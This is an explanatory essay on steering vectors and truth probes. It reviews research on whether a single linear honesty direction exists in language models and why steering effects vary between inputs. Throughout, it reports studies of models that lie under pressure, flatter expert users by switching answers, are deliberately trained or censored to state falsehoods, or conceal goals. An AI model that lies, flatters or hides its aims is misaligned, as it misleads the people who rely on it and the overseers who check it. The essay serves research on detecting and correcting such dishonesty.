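# Does uneven steering refute a single linear honesty direction in language models?

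## Background on honesty, truth probes and steering vectors

According to a line of research dating from 2023, a direction in the space of a language model's internal states represents whether the model is being honest. If a model has such an honesty direction, engineers could read it to catch lies and push the model's internal states along it to make the model more honest. Researchers have had some success with both. But the same push makes a model more honest on some inputs, has no effect on others and makes it less honest on a few. Whether this unevenness counts against a single honesty direction depends on what the idea claims, and first on what researchers measure as honesty inside a model.

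### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither module replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, can write the vector after layer ℓ as a running sum:

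h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector. The running sum is the token's *residual stream*, and its value at one token and one layer is an *activation*. The model predicts the next token from the last activation.

Each layer updates the residual stream by adding to it, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives this as the reason researchers can analyse a direction in the stream as a whole, even when they found it at one layer. For the same reason, an experimenter can write to the stream as a layer does, by adding a vector.

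Single entries of an activation are hard to interpret because the same entry often responds to unrelated subjects. Directions, which are fixed patterns across all the entries, tend to be easier to interpret. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (2025) cites the classic example from 2013, in which researchers took the vector for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman" and arrived at "queen". *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example from language models. Several fitting methods applied to film reviews produced nearly the same direction, and an activation's position along it tracked how positive the text was.

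The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings and list concepts that do not fit it. They also warn that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that a network trained to predict the next token may learn a truth direction because false statements tend to appear together. In a corpus of news articles, they found that two events mentioned in the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as chance would predict (0.0009 against 0.00044). A model that tracks whether the text so far is true can therefore predict the rest a little better. When they trained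 very small transformers on artificial data with the same pattern, the networks first memorised the facts and then, more slowly, learned to separate true sequences from false ones linearly. In this artificial data, "true" means only the answer most often paired with a subject in training, which is a weaker notion than factual truth.

### Reading, steering and ablation

A *probe* is a classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from activations. A linear probe consists of a vector w as long as the activation h, and its score is their dot product:

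score = w · h

To score an activation, one multiplies it entry by entry with the honesty direction and adds up the results. Activations that score above some cut-off count as honest, and the rest count as dishonest. Reading activations this way does not change the model's behaviour.

Steering changes it. The experimenter picks a *steering vector* v and a strength α, and replaces the activation with

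h′ = h + αv

A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction. The model continues its computation from the altered activation, and the steering effect is the resulting change in a chosen measure of honest behaviour on that input.

*Directional ablation* removes whatever the activation holds along v. With v̂ standing for v scaled to length one,

h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

Suppose activations had two entries, with h = (2, 1), and w and v were both (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Steering with α = 3 turns h into (3.8, 3.4) and raises the score to 5. Ablation turns h into (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0. Steering with α = 3 would raise the score by 3 for any h. The model's behaviour may still change by different amounts, because the later layers process the whole altered activation nonlinearly.

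Steering tests whether a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour needs it. Ablating a direction at one layer is not enough, because later layers can write it back in. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore removed a direction found at layer 40 from all 80 layers of the model. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), a study of how models represent true and false statements, specifies removal at every token position as well. As a control, the 2026 experiment also removed a random direction, which changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one run and 44 of 50 in another but left the behaviour in place. Removing the fitted direction eliminated all but a few instances of the behaviour.

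### Contrast pairs and the difference of means

The commonest recipe for a steering vector is the *difference of means*:

v = (mean of h over honest examples) − (mean of h over dishonest examples)

If the honest examples happened to be about geography and the dishonest ones about medicine, v would also carry the difference in topic. Researchers guard against this with *contrast pairs*, two texts that match in everything except the property of interest. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used a pair that many later studies have borrowed. One prompt reads "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world," and the other replaces "an honest person" with "a dishonest person." Both continue with the same statement, for instance that the Danube flows into the Black Sea. The researcher records the activation at the same token in each text and subtracts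 the second from the first. Because the statement is identical, most of its content cancels, and the remainder reflects the swapped words. Averaging these differences over many statements gives the difference of means. Zou and colleagues mostly used a closely related vector, the main axis of variation among the differences, and it distinguished held-out "honest" prompts from "dishonest" ones more than 90% of the time.

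Zou and colleagues, not the model, supplied the statements in this pair, and they drew them from a list of true ones, so neither half contains a falsehood. The label "dishonest" refers to the instruction. A vector built this way might represent an intention to deceive, but it might equally represent the adoption of a shady character, or the mismatch between a supposed liar and a true sentence. Any such accompanying feature is a *confound*.

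### Truth, honesty and lies

Truth is a property of statements. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false regardless of who says it or why. Honesty depends on whether speakers assert what they believe. Zou and colleagues adopt a definition in which an honest model asserts what it thinks is true, whether or not it is right. A *lie* is an assertion that contradicts the speaker's belief, while a mistake is a sincere assertion of a false belief. The question of Australia's capital, which is Canberra, illustrates the possible combinations.

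| The model believes | The model asserts | The statement is | The model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | true | honest |
| Sydney | Sydney | false | honest but mistaken |
| Canberra | Sydney | false | lying |
| Sydney | Canberra | true | lying, and right by accident |

All this requires some way of establishing what a model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) infer belief from consistent answers. They first put the model under pressure, for example by asking for a press statement that would read better with a false figure. Then they ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions where the answer is yes or no, and record "no belief" if these answers conflict. They count the answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the belief, but not if it is evasive. Strictly, a lie also requires an intention to mislead,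 which they build into the scenarios but do not check case by case.

The distinction between accuracy and honesty matters in practice because a test that scores only correct answers would miss lying. Across 27 models, training compute correlated strongly with accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of scenarios that produced a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

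Beliefs can also come in degrees. A model that gives Canberra a 70% chance of being correct could interpret the question as a request for its best answer or for its probabilities. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that the definition of honesty depends on the interpretation.

The datasets used to find an "honesty direction" seldom label lies in this sense. They usually label either whether a statement is true or, as in the prompt pair above, which instruction the model received. An exception is the flattery dataset that Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) use in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They first ask the model a science question without context and record its answer. Then they ask again with an invented biography of an expert user who favours one option, and label the answer a lie if the model switches to that option. This comes much closer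 to identifying cases where the model contradicts what it believes, though an expert's opinion could also change what the model believes.

### Origins in 2023

Earlier researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used such probes to change a model's output. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, a probe on LLaMA-7B's activations separated true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered the questions. Li and colleagues therefore trained a separate probe for each attention head (one of the parallel units within an attention module), picked the heads whose probes did best and shifted those heads' outputs in the truthful direction as the model generated text. This raised the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a chat version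 of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%, though strong shifts made its answers less helpful. They also found that a second probe, at right angles to the first, still did better than chance. They concluded that truth occupies a subspace with more than one direction, which bears on any claim that there is only one.

*Representation Engineering* followed in October and shifted the focus from truth to honesty. In Zou and colleagues' demonstrations, adding their honesty vector made a lying model tell the truth, and subtracting it made an honest one lie. They also acknowledged a weakness of fixed vectors, which push every activation the same way whatever the input. On TruthfulQA, the fixed vector raised a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.9% to 42.4%. A vector computed separately for each question, from a truthful and an untruthful version of the prompt, raised it to 54.0%.

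The same month, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied the narrower question of whether models represent the truth of plain factual statements. They excluded deception and cases where a model gives a wrong answer because the user requested one. Their datasets contained simple sentences about cities, number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary, together with negated versions. To test whether a direction affects what the model treats as true, they derived it from one dataset, added it to the activations of false sentences from another, and measured how far the model moved towards calling them true. On their scale, 0 is no movement and 1 is the model's confidence for true sentences. A difference-of-means direction from the city sentences moved a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 by 0.77 on false Spanish sentences. A direction from logistic regression, the standard way to train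 a probe, moved it by only 0.13, although the two directions classified the Spanish sentences about equally well. A direction that detects a property accurately can therefore work poorly for steering.

As a control, Marks and Tegmark steered with a difference of means between probable and improbable text that contained no facts, and this moved the model 0.70 of the way. They suggest that true Spanish sentences in this dataset also tend to be probable, so successful steering does not by itself show what a vector represents.

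Later work disputes how general such directions are. Ying and colleagues find both general and specialised truth directions. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that the direction for factual accuracy is largely separable from the one for resisting a user's pressure.

### AUROC

Much of that dispute rests on one statistic, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer. For example, if a detector scores two lies at 0.9 and 0.6, and three honest answers at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

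Ying and colleagues' probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but their probes for factual truth scored only about 0.55 on flattery, close to chance. The researchers trained another probe on statements that followed the "dishonest person" prompt, counting true statements as the lies because a user who had requested falsehoods would not expect the truth. This probe scored about 0.28 on ordinary factual statements. A score that far below 0.5 means that the probe picks up a relevant signal but ranks the statements backwards, and reversing its sign would give 0.72.

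AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks examples. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if its operators set the threshold on one kind of conversation and apply it to another.

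## How uneven honesty steering is in practice

A steering vector built from factual questions may make a model more honest on average, but the size of the effect may vary between questions, and on a few the vector may make the model less honest. The same method may work for honesty but fail for another behaviour, such as short-sightedness. A vector that works on factual questions may also do nothing when the model flatters a user or conceals a goal, if the examples used to build it included no such situations. Researchers have measured the variation across inputs in some detail, but mostly for behaviours other than honesty.

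### The steering effect on a single input

Most of the measurements come from questions with two answer options, one that shows the target behaviour (y⁺) and one that does not (y⁻). Before a language model picks a token, it computes a raw score for each candidate, called a logit. The difference

m(x) = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

measures how strongly the model leans towards the target answer on input x. If only the two options matter, the probability of the target answer is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so m = 0 means 50%. The steering effect on that input is

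Δm(x) = m(x) with steering − m(x) without steering

An input is *anti-steerable* if Δm(x) is negative, and the anti-steerable share is the proportion of test inputs for which this holds.

Suppose a vector moves m from −1 to 1 on one question, from 0 to 0.2 on another and from 3 to 2 on a third. The average effect is +0.4, so steering appears to work. But the third question is anti-steerable, meaning that the vector moves the model the wrong way. The model's final answer may stay the same on such a question. Here it still gives the target answer, though the probability of that answer falls from 95% to 88%.

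### Steering opinions and personality traits

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to study steering effects on individual inputs; earlier work had mostly reported averages. Nearly all of its 40 datasets came from a collection of questions that a language model had written to test other models' opinions and traits. A typical question is whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", with "Yes" and "No" as options A and B.

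For each dataset, they computed a difference of means from activations at the answer token and added this vector at the last token of new questions. They used seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to m against strength, and called the slope *steerability*. A slope of 0.8 means that m rises by about 0.8 for each unit increase in strength. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

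The slopes varied widely on every dataset, and some were negative on each. On datasets that responded well to steering, such as the one on accepting a neutral change of goals, most slopes lay near a high median. Datasets that responded poorly often had two clusters of slopes, sometimes with one below zero. On several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable.

Part of this variation comes from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomised which option was A and whether "Yes" was the target answer, which should have prevented a preference for either side. But the models were still easier to steer towards the target answer when it had a particular letter or word, and which one differed between datasets. Such a preference could produce two clusters. Suppose, for example, that adding the vector raises the target answer by 0.4 and also raises option B over option A by 1. Then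 m rises by 1.4 when B is the target answer and falls by 0.6 when A is. If each is the target half the time, the average effect is still +0.4, but half of the inputs are anti-steerable. In some of the real datasets, these preferences accounted for much of the variance, while in others most of it remained unexplained. An input can therefore be anti-steerable because of the test format, regardless of how the model represents the behaviour.

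Tan and colleagues ran the experiment on two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, which differ in size, architecture and training data. The same behaviours tended to be easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The correlation was weaker (0.47) for how much the effect varied within a dataset. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, but this leaves open which features of the dataset matter. Badly matched examples would hamper steering in both models, and so would a behaviour that neither model represents along a single direction. The choice of layer is a less likely cause, because a new search on the least steerable datasets nearly always found the same best layer.

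They also changed the prompts, for example by computing a vector under a standard system message and applying it after telling the model that it believed humans were watching it. Datasets that steered well under the original prompt mostly steered well under the new ones (rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the effects were smaller on average. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved alike, though the correlations behind this pattern were weak (−0.26 and −0.46). If the pattern held for honesty, a vector taken from situations where a model is honest would work least well where the model lies, which is where people would want to use it. However, changing an instruction is a much milder shift than going from factual questions to flattery.

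Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether different training prompts would make steering more reliable in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They used Llama-2-7B chat and 36 datasets from the same collection of opinions and traits. Each of the seven prompt types used a different combination of one or more of three components: the answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. For every dataset and prompt type, they built a vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 questions.

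Every prompt type raised m on average, and none clearly outperformed the others. Depending on the prompt type, 29% to 43% of all samples moved the wrong way. This share varied far more between datasets, from 3% to 50%. On the six least steerable datasets it was around half, as would be expected if the vector had no systematic relation to the behaviour. Some prompt types also lowered the average m on these datasets.

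The prompt types produced quite different vectors. Vectors built from the same examples with different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. *Cosine similarity* is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because repeated draws of 200 to 500 examples with the same prompt type gave almost identical vectors (above 0.99). Some of the difference arises because certain prompt types record the activation at the answer token and others just before it, where the model is predicting a different token. Still, vectors with very low cosine similarity had similar average effects and failure rates.

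### Two predictors of unreliable steering

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well steering will work for a dataset. One is how closely the activation differences agree in direction. The steering vector is the average of these differences, so each has a high cosine similarity with it when they all point roughly the same way, but the vector is short and resembles few of them when they point in many directions.

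The other predictor is how well the vector separates the two groups of activations. Projecting every activation onto the line through the two group means gives each a single score. The *discriminability index* compares the gap between the means with the spread within the groups:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean scores, and σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations. Braun and colleagues scale the line so that the means are 1 and −1. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ falls to 1, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76 for normal distributions.

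Datasets with high agreement and good separation had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun concludes that a fixed vector is too simple to approximate representations that are often nonlinear. He and his colleagues are more cautious in their joint paper, where they allow that the behaviour may lack a simple linear direction, but also that the training examples may have failed to reveal one.

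The predictors do not favour either explanation, and two more would fit them equally well. For honesty, the four possibilities are as follows.

- The model has one honesty direction, and the examples estimate it poorly. Mislabelled or badly matched pairs scatter the differences around the true direction.
- The model has several honesty directions, each for its own context. A dataset that mixes contexts gives differences that point several ways, and their average may match none of them.
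- The representation is nonlinear or spread over several layers. If honest and dishonest activations lie on curved surfaces, the difference between them depends on where the input falls, and the activation at any one layer may carry only part of the information.
- Other features vary along with honesty. If honest answers are also more hesitant in some pairs and more blunt in others, these features add their own scatter and widen both groups.

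All four lead to low agreement and poor separation. An engineer who measures either property can tell that a vector is likely to be unreliable, but not why. Both properties also describe whole datasets, so they do not explain why a vector helps on one question and backfires on another from the same dataset.

### Steering dishonest models

Little of the evidence so far concerns honesty. Among Tan and colleagues' 40 datasets, the closest are one on flattery and TruthfulQA, which labels answers by whether they are true, not by whether the model believes them. Many of the others cover topics such as religion, political views, an interest in music or a desire for power. The anti-steerable share of 29% to 43% across these behaviours is therefore not an estimate for lying. But it shows that a difference of means can be very unreliable even when its average effect is positive, so an honesty vector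 might also be unreliable.

Experiments on dishonest models address honesty more directly. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* gives examples where steering made Llama-3.3-70B honest when it would otherwise have lied. In one, the model confesses in the game Among Us, where an impostor must lie to win. But individual examples do not show how often steering fails. In *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* (2025), Wang and colleagues at Anthropic compared honesty techniques in five settings where models make statements they believe to be false. Further training (fine-tuning) on general examples of honesty raised honesty from 27% to 65%.

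Wang and colleagues also tried steering, with a vector from a single contrast pair. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) reuse this vector in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* and report that Wang and colleagues found it effective. Both halves of the pair have a system prompt that instructs the model to deceive, but one reply admits the deceptive intent and the other denies it. With only one pair, any other differences between the replies aren't averaged out of the vector. Confessing to a hidden intention is also a rather special form of honesty. Results with this vector, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about honesty steering in general.

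The models in such experiments may also not be lying at all. Researchers often use a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to show a fault, such as lying about a hidden fact. According to *Did you lie?* by Cooney, Africa and Irving, existing model organisms often do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. If training changed a model's belief along with its assertions, its false statements are sincere mistakes. A perfect honesty vector would not correct them, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the steering had failed.

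Casademunt and colleagues studied models that their Chinese developers had trained to censor political subjects, so they didn't need to train a model to lie. Two Qwen3 models often make false statements about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen Square protests, but they occasionally answer correctly, which indicates that they have the knowledge. The researchers selected 90 questions that the models often answered falsely. A separate model rated each response for accuracy and completeness and compared it with a list of established facts.

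They tried two steering vectors. One came from the single pair above, and the other was a difference of means over 306 pairs adapted from Zou and colleagues' data, with instructions to give either accurate or false information. After the researchers tuned the layer and strength on ten separate questions, the two vectors performed about equally well. Almost all the techniques in the study improved on the untreated models, but steering was not among the most effective. The most effective were fine-tuning on unrelated honesty data, placing 16 truthful question-and-answer examples in the prompt, and dropping the chat format so that the model continued a text. In the smaller model, fine-tuning raised the share of facts the model revealed over ten responses from 26% to 73%. No technique eliminated false responses.

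The 306 pairs were more useful for detecting falsehoods than for steering. A probe trained on them recognised the smaller model's censored falsehoods nearly as well as the model did when the researchers asked it to check the answers. On the larger model, the probe did worse than this self-check. The activations thus carried information about whether a censored statement was true, even though steering with a fixed vector from the same pairs was far from the best way to change the statement.

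The scores in this study also measure more than lying. A response that omits facts scores lower even if everything in it is true. Scores rose when the prompt contained ordinary chat examples unrelated to truthfulness, and Casademunt and colleagues suggest that a context full of earlier conversation weakens the models' tendency to refuse. The scores are averages over questions, so they show how well steering works on censored subjects in general, but not the share of questions on which it backfired.

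### Uncertain and confident errors

The effect of steering can also depend on how consistently a model gives the same answer. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) mainly show that the direction that best detects a concept is not the one that best steers it. They also steered three models towards abstaining (answering that they did not know), using 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset. For each question, they recorded the model's main answer, produced by always picking the most probable token, and five random samples. They counted an error as uncertain if none of the six answers was correct and at most two samples repeated the main answer, and as confident if at least four samples repeated it.

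Their steering vector was the mean activation on questions where none of the six answers was correct, minus the mean on questions where at least one was. To compare it fairly with a random direction, they chose strengths at which both changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. The table shows the change in each model's abstention rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers | Uncertain errors, random direction |
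|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +44 | +5 | +7 | +7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +30 | +4 | +3 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +18 | +2 | +1 | +1 |

The same vector turned 18% to 44% of uncertain errors into abstentions but only 2% to 5% of confident ones. A stronger push in a random direction also affected uncertain errors much more than confident ones, which suggests that almost any disturbance can change uncertain answers. The fitted vector produced more abstentions than the random direction at the same level of side effects.

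Measuring steering by how many answers change can make it look more uneven than it is. Suppose a vector raised the logit for abstaining, relative to answering, by exactly 1 on every question. A 50% chance of abstaining would rise to 73%, but a 1% chance would rise to less than 3%. The same change in logits would therefore change the chance of abstaining a lot on some questions and very little on others. This cannot explain the anti-steerable inputs that Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues found, because they measured the change in logits directly, and a uniform effect would shift the logits in the same direction on every input.

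Abstaining is different from being honest. The vector mostly reflected the difference between questions a model would decline and questions it would answer correctly, because abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the cases with no correct answer. A model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answer may well believe it, so even an ideal honesty vector should not change that answer. Uncertain errors are closer to a failure of honesty, since the model is presenting a guess as a fact.

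## What the single-direction claim says and what uneven steering can refute

"A single honesty direction" can refer to at least four different claims, and uneven steering directly contradicts only one of them. Anti-steerable inputs look like counterexamples because, if one direction controlled whether a model is honest, a push along it should never make the model less honest.

### Four claims about one direction

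- The *detection claim* is that one direction separates honest from dishonest output in every context, such as factual questions, flattery and role-play.
- The *causal claim* is that the model's own honest or dishonest behaviour runs through one direction in every context.
- The *exclusivity claim* is that no other independent direction also carries or drives honesty.
- The *uniform-control claim* is that adding one fixed vector raises honesty by a similar amount on every input.

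Each of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a different mechanism determines whether a model lies in each context, but the model always stores a record afterwards of whether its answer was false. The detection claim would be true because a probe could read this record in every context, but changing the record would not change the answer, so the causal claim would be false.

Ying and colleagues found a mild version of this gap between reading and steering. A probe trained on all their kinds of truth and deception together classified every kind well, with accuracies from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a scenario about insider trading. They then steered an 8-billion-parameter model with a general direction found in the same way. On 1,024 factual questions, they measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. The general direction lowered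 this difference by 0.07 on average, while directions specific to one kind of truth raised it by 0.05. The test was somewhat unfair to the general direction because the questions covered only factual knowledge, while that direction also reflects flattery.

The gap also exists for other concepts. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that some concepts are present in a model's activations but are not aligned with its output, and that steering along them has no effect. Across 24 concept families, a measure of this alignment predicted how far steering could change the output, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

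The causal claim can also hold without the detection claim. A model might be honest whenever its activation along a direction u exceeds some threshold, with a higher threshold when the truth is more awkward. A push along u would then always favour honesty. But an honest answer might have an activation of 3 where the threshold is 2, and a lie might have an activation of 5 where the threshold is 6. A probe along u would rate the lie as more honest than the honest answer. A linear probe can correct for this only if the threshold can also be read along some direction.

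Even if both claims hold, they may hold for different directions. The best detector gives less weight to noisy features, but a difference of means doesn't account for noise. Sadeghi and Becker note that if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, and their means differ by Δμ, the score along Σ⁻¹Δμ has the highest AUROC of any score. Suppose the means differ by 1 on each of two independent features, with variances of 1 and 4. The difference of means is (1, 1), with an AUROC of about 0.74, while the best detector uses the direction (1, 0.25), with an AUROC of about 0.79.

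The exclusivity claim fails if the model copies its decision to lie from u to another direction, perhaps to choose a suitable tone. The causal claim would still hold, because the decision itself depends on u. Such a copy is hard to establish with probes. Ying and colleagues removed the direction of their general probe from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this. The first five directions, all perpendicular to each other, worked well across all their datasets. This can happen even if only one direction carries honesty. If that direction is (1, 0) and the first probe is slightly off at (0.8, 0.6), a second probe at (0.6, −0.8) is perpendicular to the first and still picks up 60% of the gap between honest and dishonest activations. The number of probes that work is therefore an unreliable count of the directions a model uses.

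Uniform control does not require any representation of honesty. In the last layer, the logits are a linear function of the activation, apart from a rescaling step. If the honest answer to every test question is "No", a vector that raises the logit of "No" will increase measured honesty by about the same amount on every question.

### From linear representation to uniform control

It is natural to expect uniform control from a concept with a linear direction. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derive it from the linear representation hypothesis. They assume that an activation is a weighted sum of concept directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other. They also assume that the probability p the model assigns to a concept depends on that concept's weight β as follows:

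log(p / (1 − p)) = aβ + b

Adding α times the concept's direction raises β by α and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the log-odds on the left rise by aα for every input. If answers follow these internal probabilities, adding a happiness vector should raise the log-odds of a happy answer by the same amount on gloomy inputs as on any others.

Bigelow and colleagues tested their account by steering Llama-3.1-8B on yes-or-no questions about five personas, such as narcissism and moral nihilism. They also placed up to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt. Their formula for the log-odds is the sum of a constant, a term that grows with the number of examples, and a term proportional to steering strength. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured results, but the pattern did not hold under very strong steering.

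However, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over questions. An average can follow a smooth curve even if some questions respond strongly and others move the wrong way, as Tan and colleagues found with questions from the same collection. Bigelow and colleagues also found models in which steering had no clear effect, but they do not conclude that these models lack a linear direction. The models might represent the concept nonlinearly or not at all, or the method for building the vector might be inadequate.

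### The refutation argument and its hidden premises

In its simplest form, the argument against a single honesty direction is:

1. If one direction drives honesty, adding the researchers' steering vector makes the model more honest on every input.
2. On some inputs, it does not.
3. Therefore, no single direction drives honesty.

The argument is valid, and the evidence for the second premise is strong for opinions and personality traits, if thinner for honesty. The weakness lies in the first premise, which is true only if five further conditions hold:

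- The steering vector points along the direction that drives honesty. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, point out that even when a concept has a linear direction, a vector computed from a limited set of examples can pick up other features that accompany it.
- The strength suits every input. A push may be too weak to overcome the model's initial preference on one input. On another, it may be so strong that it moves the activation outside the range that later layers learned to process.
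- Later layers respond to the push in the same way on every input, even though they are nonlinear.
- The measure of behaviour tracks honesty and not, for instance, a preference for option B.
- The model knows the answer. If a model sincerely believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an honesty vector could make it more likely to answer "Sydney". A researcher who scores accuracy would record this as a reversal.

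Uneven steering shows that the causal claim and these five conditions can't all be true. It doesn't show which of them is false.

Braun draws a stronger conclusion in his thesis. He describes the limitations of steering vectors as a way to diagnose where the linear representation hypothesis fails, whether because features are entangled, directions rotate between contexts or representations are nonlinear. But he also lists another possible cause of these limitations, a steering strength that suits some inputs and not others. This could happen even if every behaviour had its own direction, so a steering failure alone does not show that the hypothesis fails.

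Ying and colleagues reject a similar inference by earlier researchers, who took a probe's failure to transfer between contexts as evidence against a general truth direction. The success of Ying and colleagues' joint training suggests that training on a single context may not find the general direction.

Uneven steering could still be evidence against a single direction without refuting it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely uneven steering is with several directions than with one. Steering is even only if several demanding conditions all hold, so it is likely to be uneven in either case. If, for illustration, the probability of uneven steering were 90% with one direction and 99% with several, observing it would multiply the odds in favour of several by only 1.1.

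The uniform-control claim is much easier to refute, because it is about the effects of adding a vector, not about what causes the model's own behaviour. If the measure of honesty is sound, a clear reversal refutes this claim for the vector, layer and strength tested. It refutes the causal and exclusivity claims only if the other conditions also hold. The detection claim is about reading activations, so steering results do not directly test it.

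### How a fixed vector changes an answer

Calculus makes the third condition more precise. Let m again be the difference in logits, or margin, here between the honest and the dishonest answer. Once an experimenter has chosen a layer to steer, the later layers turn the activation at that layer into a value of m. The gradient g(x) is a list with one number for each entry of the activation, and each number is the rate at which m rises when that entry increases on input x. For a small push, the contributions of all the entries add up to

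Δm(x) ≈ α g(x) · v

Steering uses the same strength α and vector v on every input, but the gradient g(x) varies because the slope of a nonlinear function depends on where it is measured. Steering is therefore uniform only if g(x) · v is about the same for all inputs. A probe can separate honest from dishonest activations perfectly even when steering has very uneven effects, because the probe depends on where the activations lie, not on how the answer would change if they moved.

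For a larger push, the formula is exact if we replace g(x) with its average along the straight path from the unsteered to the steered activation. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of steering and refusal, approximates such averages by computing gradients at evenly spaced points on the path. If the slope changes sign along the path, a strong push can undo the benefit of a weak one.

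As an example, suppose u is the true honesty direction, and w is a perpendicular direction for some other feature that affects the answer. Both have length one. The researchers' estimate is v = 0.8u + 0.6w, which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true direction, and they steer with α = 2. If the gains on u and w are the components of the gradient along these directions, the effect is

Δm = 2 × (0.8 × gain on u + 0.6 × gain on w)

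The table shows the result for invented gains in three contexts, along with the effect of steering with u itself.

| Context | Gain on u | Gain on w | Effect of v | Effect of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Flattery | 1 | −2 | −0.8 | 2 |
| Role-play | 0.2 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.4 |

With the estimated vector, steering works well on factual questions, backfires on flattery and does little in role-play. The true direction works as well for flattery as for factual questions, so these uneven results don't show that each context has its own mechanism. Steering backfires on flattery because the u part of the estimated vector contributes +1.6 and the w part contributes −2.4. On factual questions, the estimated vector outperforms the true direction, so a researcher who compared the two on such questions would choose the wrong one.

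Steering with u removes the reversal, but the effect in role-play is still only a fifth of the effect in the other contexts, because later layers respond weakly there. No single strength makes the three effects equal. According to the formula, raising the strength to 10 would raise the effect in role-play to 2 and the effects in the other contexts to 10.

A reversal is harder to reconcile with a single honesty direction than a weak effect, which could occur even if researchers had estimated the direction perfectly. If the push is small and the measure is sound, a reversal means that either the estimate is wrong or the model's response to the true direction changes sign between inputs. In the second case, moving further along u would not always make the model more honest, which would count against the causal claim as most people understand it.

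A fixed vector may also be a poor way to change a concept that has a single direction. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) proposes dual steering, which selects the activation that changes the model's predictions least among those that a linear probe would score at the desired level. To change "He is my…" from male to female, for example, it would ideally move probability from masculine words to their feminine counterparts and leave everything else unchanged. The required shift generally depends on the starting activation, so no single vector is the best way to change the concept, even though a single direction is enough to read it.

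### Equal shifts and unequal answers

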